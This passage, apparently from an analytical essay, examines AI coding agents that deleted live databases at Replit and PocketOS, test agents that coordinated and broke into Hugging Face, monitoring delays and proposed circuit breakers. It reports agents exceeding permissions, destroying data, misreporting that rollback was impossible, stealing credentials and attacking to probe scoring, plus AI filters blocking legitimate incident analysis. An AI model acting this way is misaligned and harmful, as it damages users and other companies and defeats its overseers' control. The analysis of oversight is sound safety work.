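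The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it. The safeguard that worked was a rollback after the deletion. A rollback returns an app to an earlier state and reverses changes to its database, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described it. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. Lemkin had relied on the agent for information about the damage, so its false claim delayed the repair.

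According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation and the planning mode can prevent a deletion, while rollback only helps reverse one.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single command. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer. Some reports give the date as Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday, and Crane wrote that day that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon".

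The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a mismatch in its login details. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that it tried to fix the problem, without asking a person, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Its access token had far more authority than the job required, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

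The agent apparently had safety rules, because when Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the ones it had broken. As with Replit's freeze, nothing enforced those rules. The backups failed too, because the same command deleted them.

Accounts of the recovery are hard to reconcile. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, but that full reconstruction would take weeks.

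The PocketOS deletion was a jump because nobody could act between the command and its completion. A monitor would have had to catch the agent earlier, when it decided to delete something or picked up a token it didn't need. It is unclear how long those steps took, so there may have been a few seconds to intervene or several minutes. A check before the command ran, like the order limit that Knight Capital lacked, would have worked in either case. The Replit deletion was probably also a jump, but nobody has said how long it took.

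### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident lasted days, and people had many chances to respond. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

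Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

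Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including their preparations elsewhere, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. OpenAI's technical report puts the first theft of data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 that day. Twenty-six minutes later, an agent had shared stolen credentials with the others. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face machine, and within another 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

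Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack while it was happening, but the company's systems ranked the alerts too low, so staff did not see how they were connected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that an AI system for sorting alerts eventually connected them "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. The security team cut off network access that day, and the last recorded action came at 14:14, almost 58 hours after the first theft.

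It is less clear how much of the attack this response prevented. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, but could not determine why. The attack may therefore have already been winding down when Hugging Face acted, although agents were still copying source code on Monday morning.

A different AI guardrail slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to an open model on its own machines, which did in hours what would usually have taken days. Companies that rely on AI to react faster need to know beforehand that the model will do the work.

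Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials to stop further access, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models. But the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset, which new credentials could not undo.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. The table draws on its technical report and its blog post.

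| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident still did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity in the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after agents had overloaded an internal service | Staff found that agents had administrator access, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July |
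| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the tests |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The earlier warnings matter more for judging the reaction delay. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the first theft and less than a day after agents first gained administrator access to the internal service. The monitor was fast enough, but the people who investigated its alert let the run continue. Knight Capital's staff also failed to act on early warnings.

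In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

This makes the Hugging Face incident mainly a case of reaction delay. Individual steps, such as the first theft of data, may have been too quick for anyone to interrupt. But the whole attack took many steps over several days, and stopping the tests at almost any point before 11 July would have prevented the break-in.

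### A thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. Its monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour if they find something severe. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't answer a page.

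For the alert of 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33. The agents started reading the stored secrets at about 14:43, so a pause that stopped them immediately and completely would have kept them from doing so. On 11 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come just too late to keep the first stolen credentials from spreading, but early enough to prevent nearly everything that followed. At PocketOS, it would have come too late to prevent the deletion, because 30 minutes is about 200 times as long as the deletion took.

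OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors existed in July but were not running on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they work. This is like choosing the multiplier for a CPPI product after seeing the crash. No one outside the company has publicly checked the claim. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a summary of the METR report that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

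Another OpenAI safeguard, called auto-review, depends less on speed. Before a command that needs special permission runs, a second model examines it and, if it is risky, either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give the exact share or say how many harmless commands auto-review would have stopped. Even so, it is the better approach for cases like PocketOS, provided the agent can't get around it.

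### Agents that recruited other agents

The attack grew partly because agents read each other's messages. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, most agents active on the board were taking part in the attack, and METR estimates that about 60% of the messages concerned it.

OpenAI describes one agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI also contributed to the growth by launching more agents on 10 and 11 July.

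This resembles how some investors sold in 1987 because others were selling. It isn't strictly feedback, because no protective rule was involved. The agents' concern about the scoring program is closer to feedback. They already had the correct answers, but then attacked another company because they expected a check against cheating. If METR is right about their motives, their expectation of a safeguard made the harm worse, even though OpenAI had not built that safeguard.

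OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a search for solutions to the tasks, which would make this explanation less important. METR's team read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but the volume forced them to leave most of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The evidence therefore supports some role for feedback but doesn't establish how much it contributed.

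### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The state says the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it is working to address misaligned behaviour by its models, and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

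The earlier warnings help the state's case. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in these tests had taken over an internal service, and the company restarted the tests two days later. The state would find it harder to show that the people who made that decision expected an attack on another company, because they did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's reply may help it argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it does little to show that the harm was unforeseeable, since a company can more easily foresee a problem that all its competitors share.

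OpenAI has conceded part of the point. Its technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the blog post published the same day uses "should have" instead of "could have".

### How often monitors stop agents in time

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often monitors stop an agent before it does harm. Most of the available counts are of failures. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

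These numbers can't show how well monitoring works because they leave out the attempts it stopped. If agents tried to exceed their limits 100 times and staff lost control 80 times, the safeguards worked in 20% of cases. If staff lost control 80 times in 8,000 attempts, the safeguards worked in 99%. Public accounts of database deletions also leave out the ones that were prevented. Crane's account of losing a database drew millions of views, but when a hosting company's confirmation request prevents a deletion, the founder has no loss to report.

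One near miss became public in July. Vectra AI, a company that sells security software, describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off an alert, but nothing leaked. The institute also found that every model it tested attempted this kind of shortcut, which suggests that contained attempts are much more common than break-ins. The model failed in this case because the institute's systems kept it out, so the incident is better evidence for strong isolation than for fast monitoring.

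METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. To estimate how often safeguards succeed, companies would also have to record blocked attempts and how long it took to respond to each alert.

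## A Federal Reserve staff model and the proposals for AI circuit breakers

In the UK AI Security Institute's near miss, isolation kept the model out and the monitor only raised the alarm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two members of the Federal Reserve's staff, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that prevention of this kind is the only protection that works when harm is irreversible. They apply the mathematics of bank losses and price jumps to AI agents, and prove that no monitoring policy changes the chance of an irreversible event. The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on one assumption.

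The monograph is preliminary and presents its authors' views, not the Federal Reserve's. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers to illustrate the mathematics, without using data from real agents.

### Probability, severity and reach

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to AI agents:

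expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of at least one harmful action depends on how long the agent works without review. If each of n steps has a chance h of being harmful, that probability is 1 − (1 − h)^n, which has the same form as the formula for a CPPI product with n trading dates.

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can repair. The repairable share is the chance of detecting the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of fixing it once detected. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee also call "blast radius", is the number of records, accounts or dollars that the action can affect.

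Their main example is a customer-service agent that takes 12 consequential steps in a session. In an ordinary session, each step has a 0.4% chance of causing financial harm, or 4.7% over the session, and 15% of any harm is irreparable. In the 3% of sessions that are attacked, the chance rises to 18% per step, or 91% over the session. The irreparable share rises to 75%, and the harm's reach is 2.5 times as large. Together, these changes multiply the expected harm by about 240.

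A firm that averages each factor over all sessions and then multiplies the averages will miss this. In the simulation, it would expect to lose $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775.

Nagaraj and Lee also write that doubling the number of steps between reviews more than doubles the probability of harm. Under their formula, however, going from 12 steps to 24 raises the probability from 4.7% to 9.2%, which is slightly less than double.

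### What carries over from banking

Nagaraj and Lee think that the way banks supervise their own models would work for AI agents with few changes. A firm should keep a register of its agents, have independent staff look for their flaws, and audit the whole process. In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. This method is especially useful for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous situations in advance.

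Diversification reduces risk less when AI agents run on the same model. In the simulation, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 against its recoverable financial losses. With 256 agents that fail independently, the buffer falls to $153 per agent, because some agents have good sessions while others have bad ones. If all 256 run on the same AI model, it falls only to $782 per agent, since one fault can affect them all at once. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want to limit how many agents depend on any one model. Grossman had a similar worry about portfolio insurance, which was safe for one fund but not for many funds selling together.

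Bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, has no counterpart at all in their view. They give three reasons:

- AI harm comes in several kinds, such as lost money, leaked records and broken rules. There is no agreed exchange rate between them, so no single reserve can cover the total.
- A dollar of capital covers a dollar of any loss, but protections against AI harm are not interchangeable. Hours set aside for human review cannot restore a deleted file.
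- Some harm is irreversible. A company can't take back leaked data by holding a reserve.

The last reason is the most convincing. The other two are matters of degree, because courts and insurers regularly put a price on harm that isn't financial. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes something close to capital. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party. This could work for a mistaken payment, but it would not have recovered the private data that agents copied from Hugging Face.

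Spare capacity is another possible substitute. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, notes in the speech *Agents of change* that deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails financially. Breeden asks whether cyberattacks call for an equivalent, such as systems that let one bank take over another's basic functions. Like capital, such systems must be in place before the loss, but they restore a service instead of compensating for the loss with money.

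### How often a monitor has to look

Monitoring can work well against harm that builds up gradually and can be reversed. Nagaraj and Lee model an agent whose risk level, such as the size of its trading position, drifts towards a limit. Operators can stop it in time if

detection delay + reaction time < distance to the limit ÷ speed of the drift

This is the same comparison that explained Knight Capital's overshoot. Nagaraj and Lee call it a Nyquist condition, after a rule in signal processing about how often to sample a signal. Their main addition is a formula for the detection delay. Each reading is noisy, so a monitor usually needs several before it can distinguish a real drift from chance:

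average detection delay = time between readings × (½ + ln(1/α) ÷ D)

Here α is the false-alarm level, which is lower for a more cautious monitor, and D measures how much information one reading gives about the drift. The ½ is there because the drift starts, on average, halfway between two readings.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example of a trading agent, α is 0.001 and D is 0.2, so detection takes about 35 times the interval between readings. The agent would reach its limit in 20 seconds, and the response takes 0.05 seconds. The first and last rows below are their cases, and the other two follow from the formula.

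| Time between readings | Average detection delay | Distance to the limit covered before the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 18% |
| 0.5 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 88% |
| 1 second | 35 seconds | All of it |
| 30 seconds | 17.5 minutes | All of it |

A monitor that takes one reading a second is too slow to catch a 20-second drift, because it needs about 35 readings to detect it. Raising α to 0.01 cuts this to about 24 readings but allows more false alarms.

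The operators also need time to spare, because the drift isn't perfectly steady. If the total delay is exactly 20 seconds, the agent passes the limit before the response in more than half of cases.

The same problem could affect AI developers' periodic capability tests. The margins calculated earlier for those tests are sufficient only if a single test reveals a model's true level. With tests every six months and a capability that doubles every four months, the required margin was 2.8. If a developer needed three tests in a row to be sure of the level, the margin would have to be about 23 to cover 18 months of growth.

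Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, adding more monitors can never reduce the error variance below 30% of a single monitor's. A fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four therefore barely reduces the error.

A given set of monitors will also miss some changes, however often the monitors run. Suppose they count a coding agent's destructive commands but don't record which files the commands affect. If the agent switches from a scratch copy of the code to the main version, the count stays the same. To detect the switch, the operator needs a different kind of monitor.

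### The theorem about irreversible events

The model treats irreversible actions separately, such as an executed trade, a payment, or the deletion of a live database. If such actions occur at random, Λ times a year on average, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−ΛT), as in Cont and Tankov's formula for jumps.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that this probability does not depend on the number of monitors, how often they take readings, the alarm threshold or the operators' power to intervene. It falls only if someone reduces Λ beforehand by removing the agent's ability to perform the action.

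The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The action is instantaneous, with no time between its start and the point at which it becomes final.
- How often it happens depends only on the tools and permissions that the agent has.
- Nothing that monitors or operators do while the agent is running changes that frequency, or how often the agent starts to misbehave.

The proof then takes only a few lines. If nothing done while the agent is running can affect how often the action happens, no monitoring policy can either. The conclusion therefore nearly restates the last assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, describing the result as a corollary of an assumption they have to defend.

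The assumption is reasonable for share prices, because a fund manager cannot intercept a company's bad news before it reaches the market. But an AI agent's commands usually pass through systems that its operator controls. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitors can see drafted orders and attempted commands before they reach a gate that may block them. Operators can also halt the agent, but the theorem assumes that irreversible actions continue at the same rate after the halt.

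Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the action, and that the operator learns of the action only when it happens. That is true when there is no warning. But suppose an agent takes irreversible actions only while misbehaving, on average once per 24 hours of misbehaviour, and would misbehave for 10 hours if nobody stopped it. The chance of at least one such action is 34% if nobody intervenes. If a monitor detects the misbehaviour and operators shut the agent down after an hour, the chance falls to 4%. The Hugging Face break-in was more like this case, since OpenAI had warnings weeks before the first theft of data. The PocketOS deletion was closer to the case the theorem describes, because the agent may have given only seconds of warning.

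An earlier theorem in the monograph, about a single agent, also assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee concede that this assumption describes how a particular system is built and is not a universal law. If review blocks a share q of these actions, the harm they cause falls to a fraction 1 − q of its original level.

In the worst case they consider, irreversible transfers cost an average of $147,979 per session in the worst 1% of sessions. Review would have to block about 98.3% of the transfers to meet the firm's limit of $2,500.

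In their own simulation, review can block irreversible transfers, and reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can't examine everything. Even with the most review, about 0.66 sessions in every 1,000 still include an irreversible transfer, or 660 a year for a firm with a million sessions. This is a better argument for prevention than the theorem, because even review that works doesn't work well enough at that volume. But unlike the theorem, it depends on the invented numbers.

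### Holding an action for approval

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies if an action becomes final only some time after it starts. A bank can delay a payment, for example, or a hosting company can keep deleted data for a day before erasing it. As the delay grows beyond the time needed to detect a problem and react, the action becomes about as controllable as a gradual drift.

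Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory hold or confirmation step as prevention because it changes what the agent can do on its own. They also count a trading firm's limit on order size, although a system has to check every order against it while the agent is running. But they class human approval as a runtime control when an alarm triggers it. If every check that reliably happens in time counts as prevention, it is true by definition that only prevention works. A more useful distinction is whether a check happens before or after the action is final.

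Holds also differ in what happens if nobody responds. If the action goes ahead unless someone objects, the hold has to be longer than the reaction delay. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff have 30 minutes to judge an alert, so a ten-minute hold on deletions could expire before they had decided. If the action waits for approval, a slow reviewer causes a delay but no harm, and safety depends on whether the reviewer recognises a dangerous request.

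However, Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to approve all of an agent's actions. Tomašev and colleagues expect human checks to become impractical at high volumes, and add that a very capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

Nagaraj and Lee's split of expected harm suggests holding any action that could cause far-reaching harm that nobody could repair. That would clearly include deleting a company's live database together with its backups, but not most of a coding agent's work.

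### Proposals for circuit breakers

A hold applies to one action at a time. Both Tomašev et al. and Breeden consider halts that would stop many agents at once, just as a trading halt stops many investors.

Tomašev and colleagues think groups of specialised agents may reach human-level general ability before any single AI system does. They want such agents to buy services from each other in a closed market, under rules partly borrowed from finance. Breeden is concerned about AI agents that trade in real financial markets, where many might react to the same event in the same way.

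| Proposal | What triggers it | What it stops | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker (Tomašev and colleagues) | A sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast | At first only the fastest agents or one part of the market, through fees or rate limits; at worst, all non-essential activity | Feedback between agents |
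| Capability limit (Tomašev and colleagues) | Agents creating many new agents, hoarding computing power, or suddenly scoring much higher on tests | The agents concerned, through quarantine and limits on resources | Capabilities that grow faster than people can react |
| Market-wide guardrail (Breeden) | Faulty AI models causing a market meltdown, with no threshold yet | Some or all trading across the market | Feedback between trading agents |

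These halts would do little against a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS, which causes no burst of transactions.

When a circuit breaker halts trading, American exchanges reopen after a set time, whatever caused the fall, but the agent market proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would resume full operation only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That makes sense for a software fault, which waiting does not fix. But it makes false alarms more disruptive, and the paper gives no numbers for the thresholds. American exchanges, which have far more data, have changed their thresholds repeatedly since 1988.

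Tomašev and colleagues would also keep the monitoring details secret from the agents to prevent them from gaming it. Secrecy could discourage agents from rushing to act before a halt, but some may try to find the rules, as OpenAI's agents apparently did at Hugging Face.

Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a trade. An agent may have passed parts of its task to other agents, which keep working after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track all delegated work. They think automated overseers may need the authority to stop agents, because people would be too slow.

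Breeden's proposal is less developed, as the Bank of England is still exploring whether such guardrails are needed. With Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, it is experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents make them trade in the same direction. Seers (2026), reporting on the speech for Reuters, saw a possible change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. There is little experience to learn from, since trading firms, according to Breeden, still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

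Some AI agents may be buying when prices fall. A kill switch that stopped only the agents, rather than everyone, would remove those buyers, much as the futures market lost its arbitrageurs in October 1987.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) provides some evidence on which kind of halt works. Wang and Saxena had hundreds of AI agents trade in an artificial market and showed them a fake headline. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run. The pause that American exchanges apply to individual large stocks never started in the 300 runs with the headline. The crashes disappeared when Wang and Saxena added automatic halts that did not wait for the AI model to respond, and hard loss limits enforced outside the model. This supports putting the controls close to each agent, so that they can act before orders reach the market. But real markets include many other traders,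 who might have bought the shares or joined the selling.

### Doubts about the comparison with markets

A trading halt works because trades in a listed share pass through a few venues that can all stop. AI agents, however, run on many companies' machines and can act through any website or program they have access to. Tomašev and colleagues propose a closed market that would serve as the exchange for agents, monitoring and controlling everything that goes in or out. They admit that this creates a "leakage problem": the market has economic value only if agents can affect the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a possible way out. OpenAI's test agents, for example, gained internet access they were not supposed to have.

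A stock exchange also has a simple trigger for halting trading, a fall in an index. AI harm has no comparable measure if, as Nagaraj and Lee argue, leaked records and lost money have no common unit. Tomašev and colleagues use several indicators instead, but most of them measure how busy the agents are, so a surge of useful work could set them off and they might miss a slow theft of data.

Pausing an agent can do damage, for instance if it has moved only half of a database. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by exempting essential activity from a full halt and asking for procedures to resume work safely. However, someone then has to decide in advance what is essential, and an exempt agent could be the faulty one.

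Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because overseers can watch the transactions between agents and don't have to understand the reasoning inside one model. The Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support, since investigators could read the messages the agents had used to coordinate, but they read them only after the attack.
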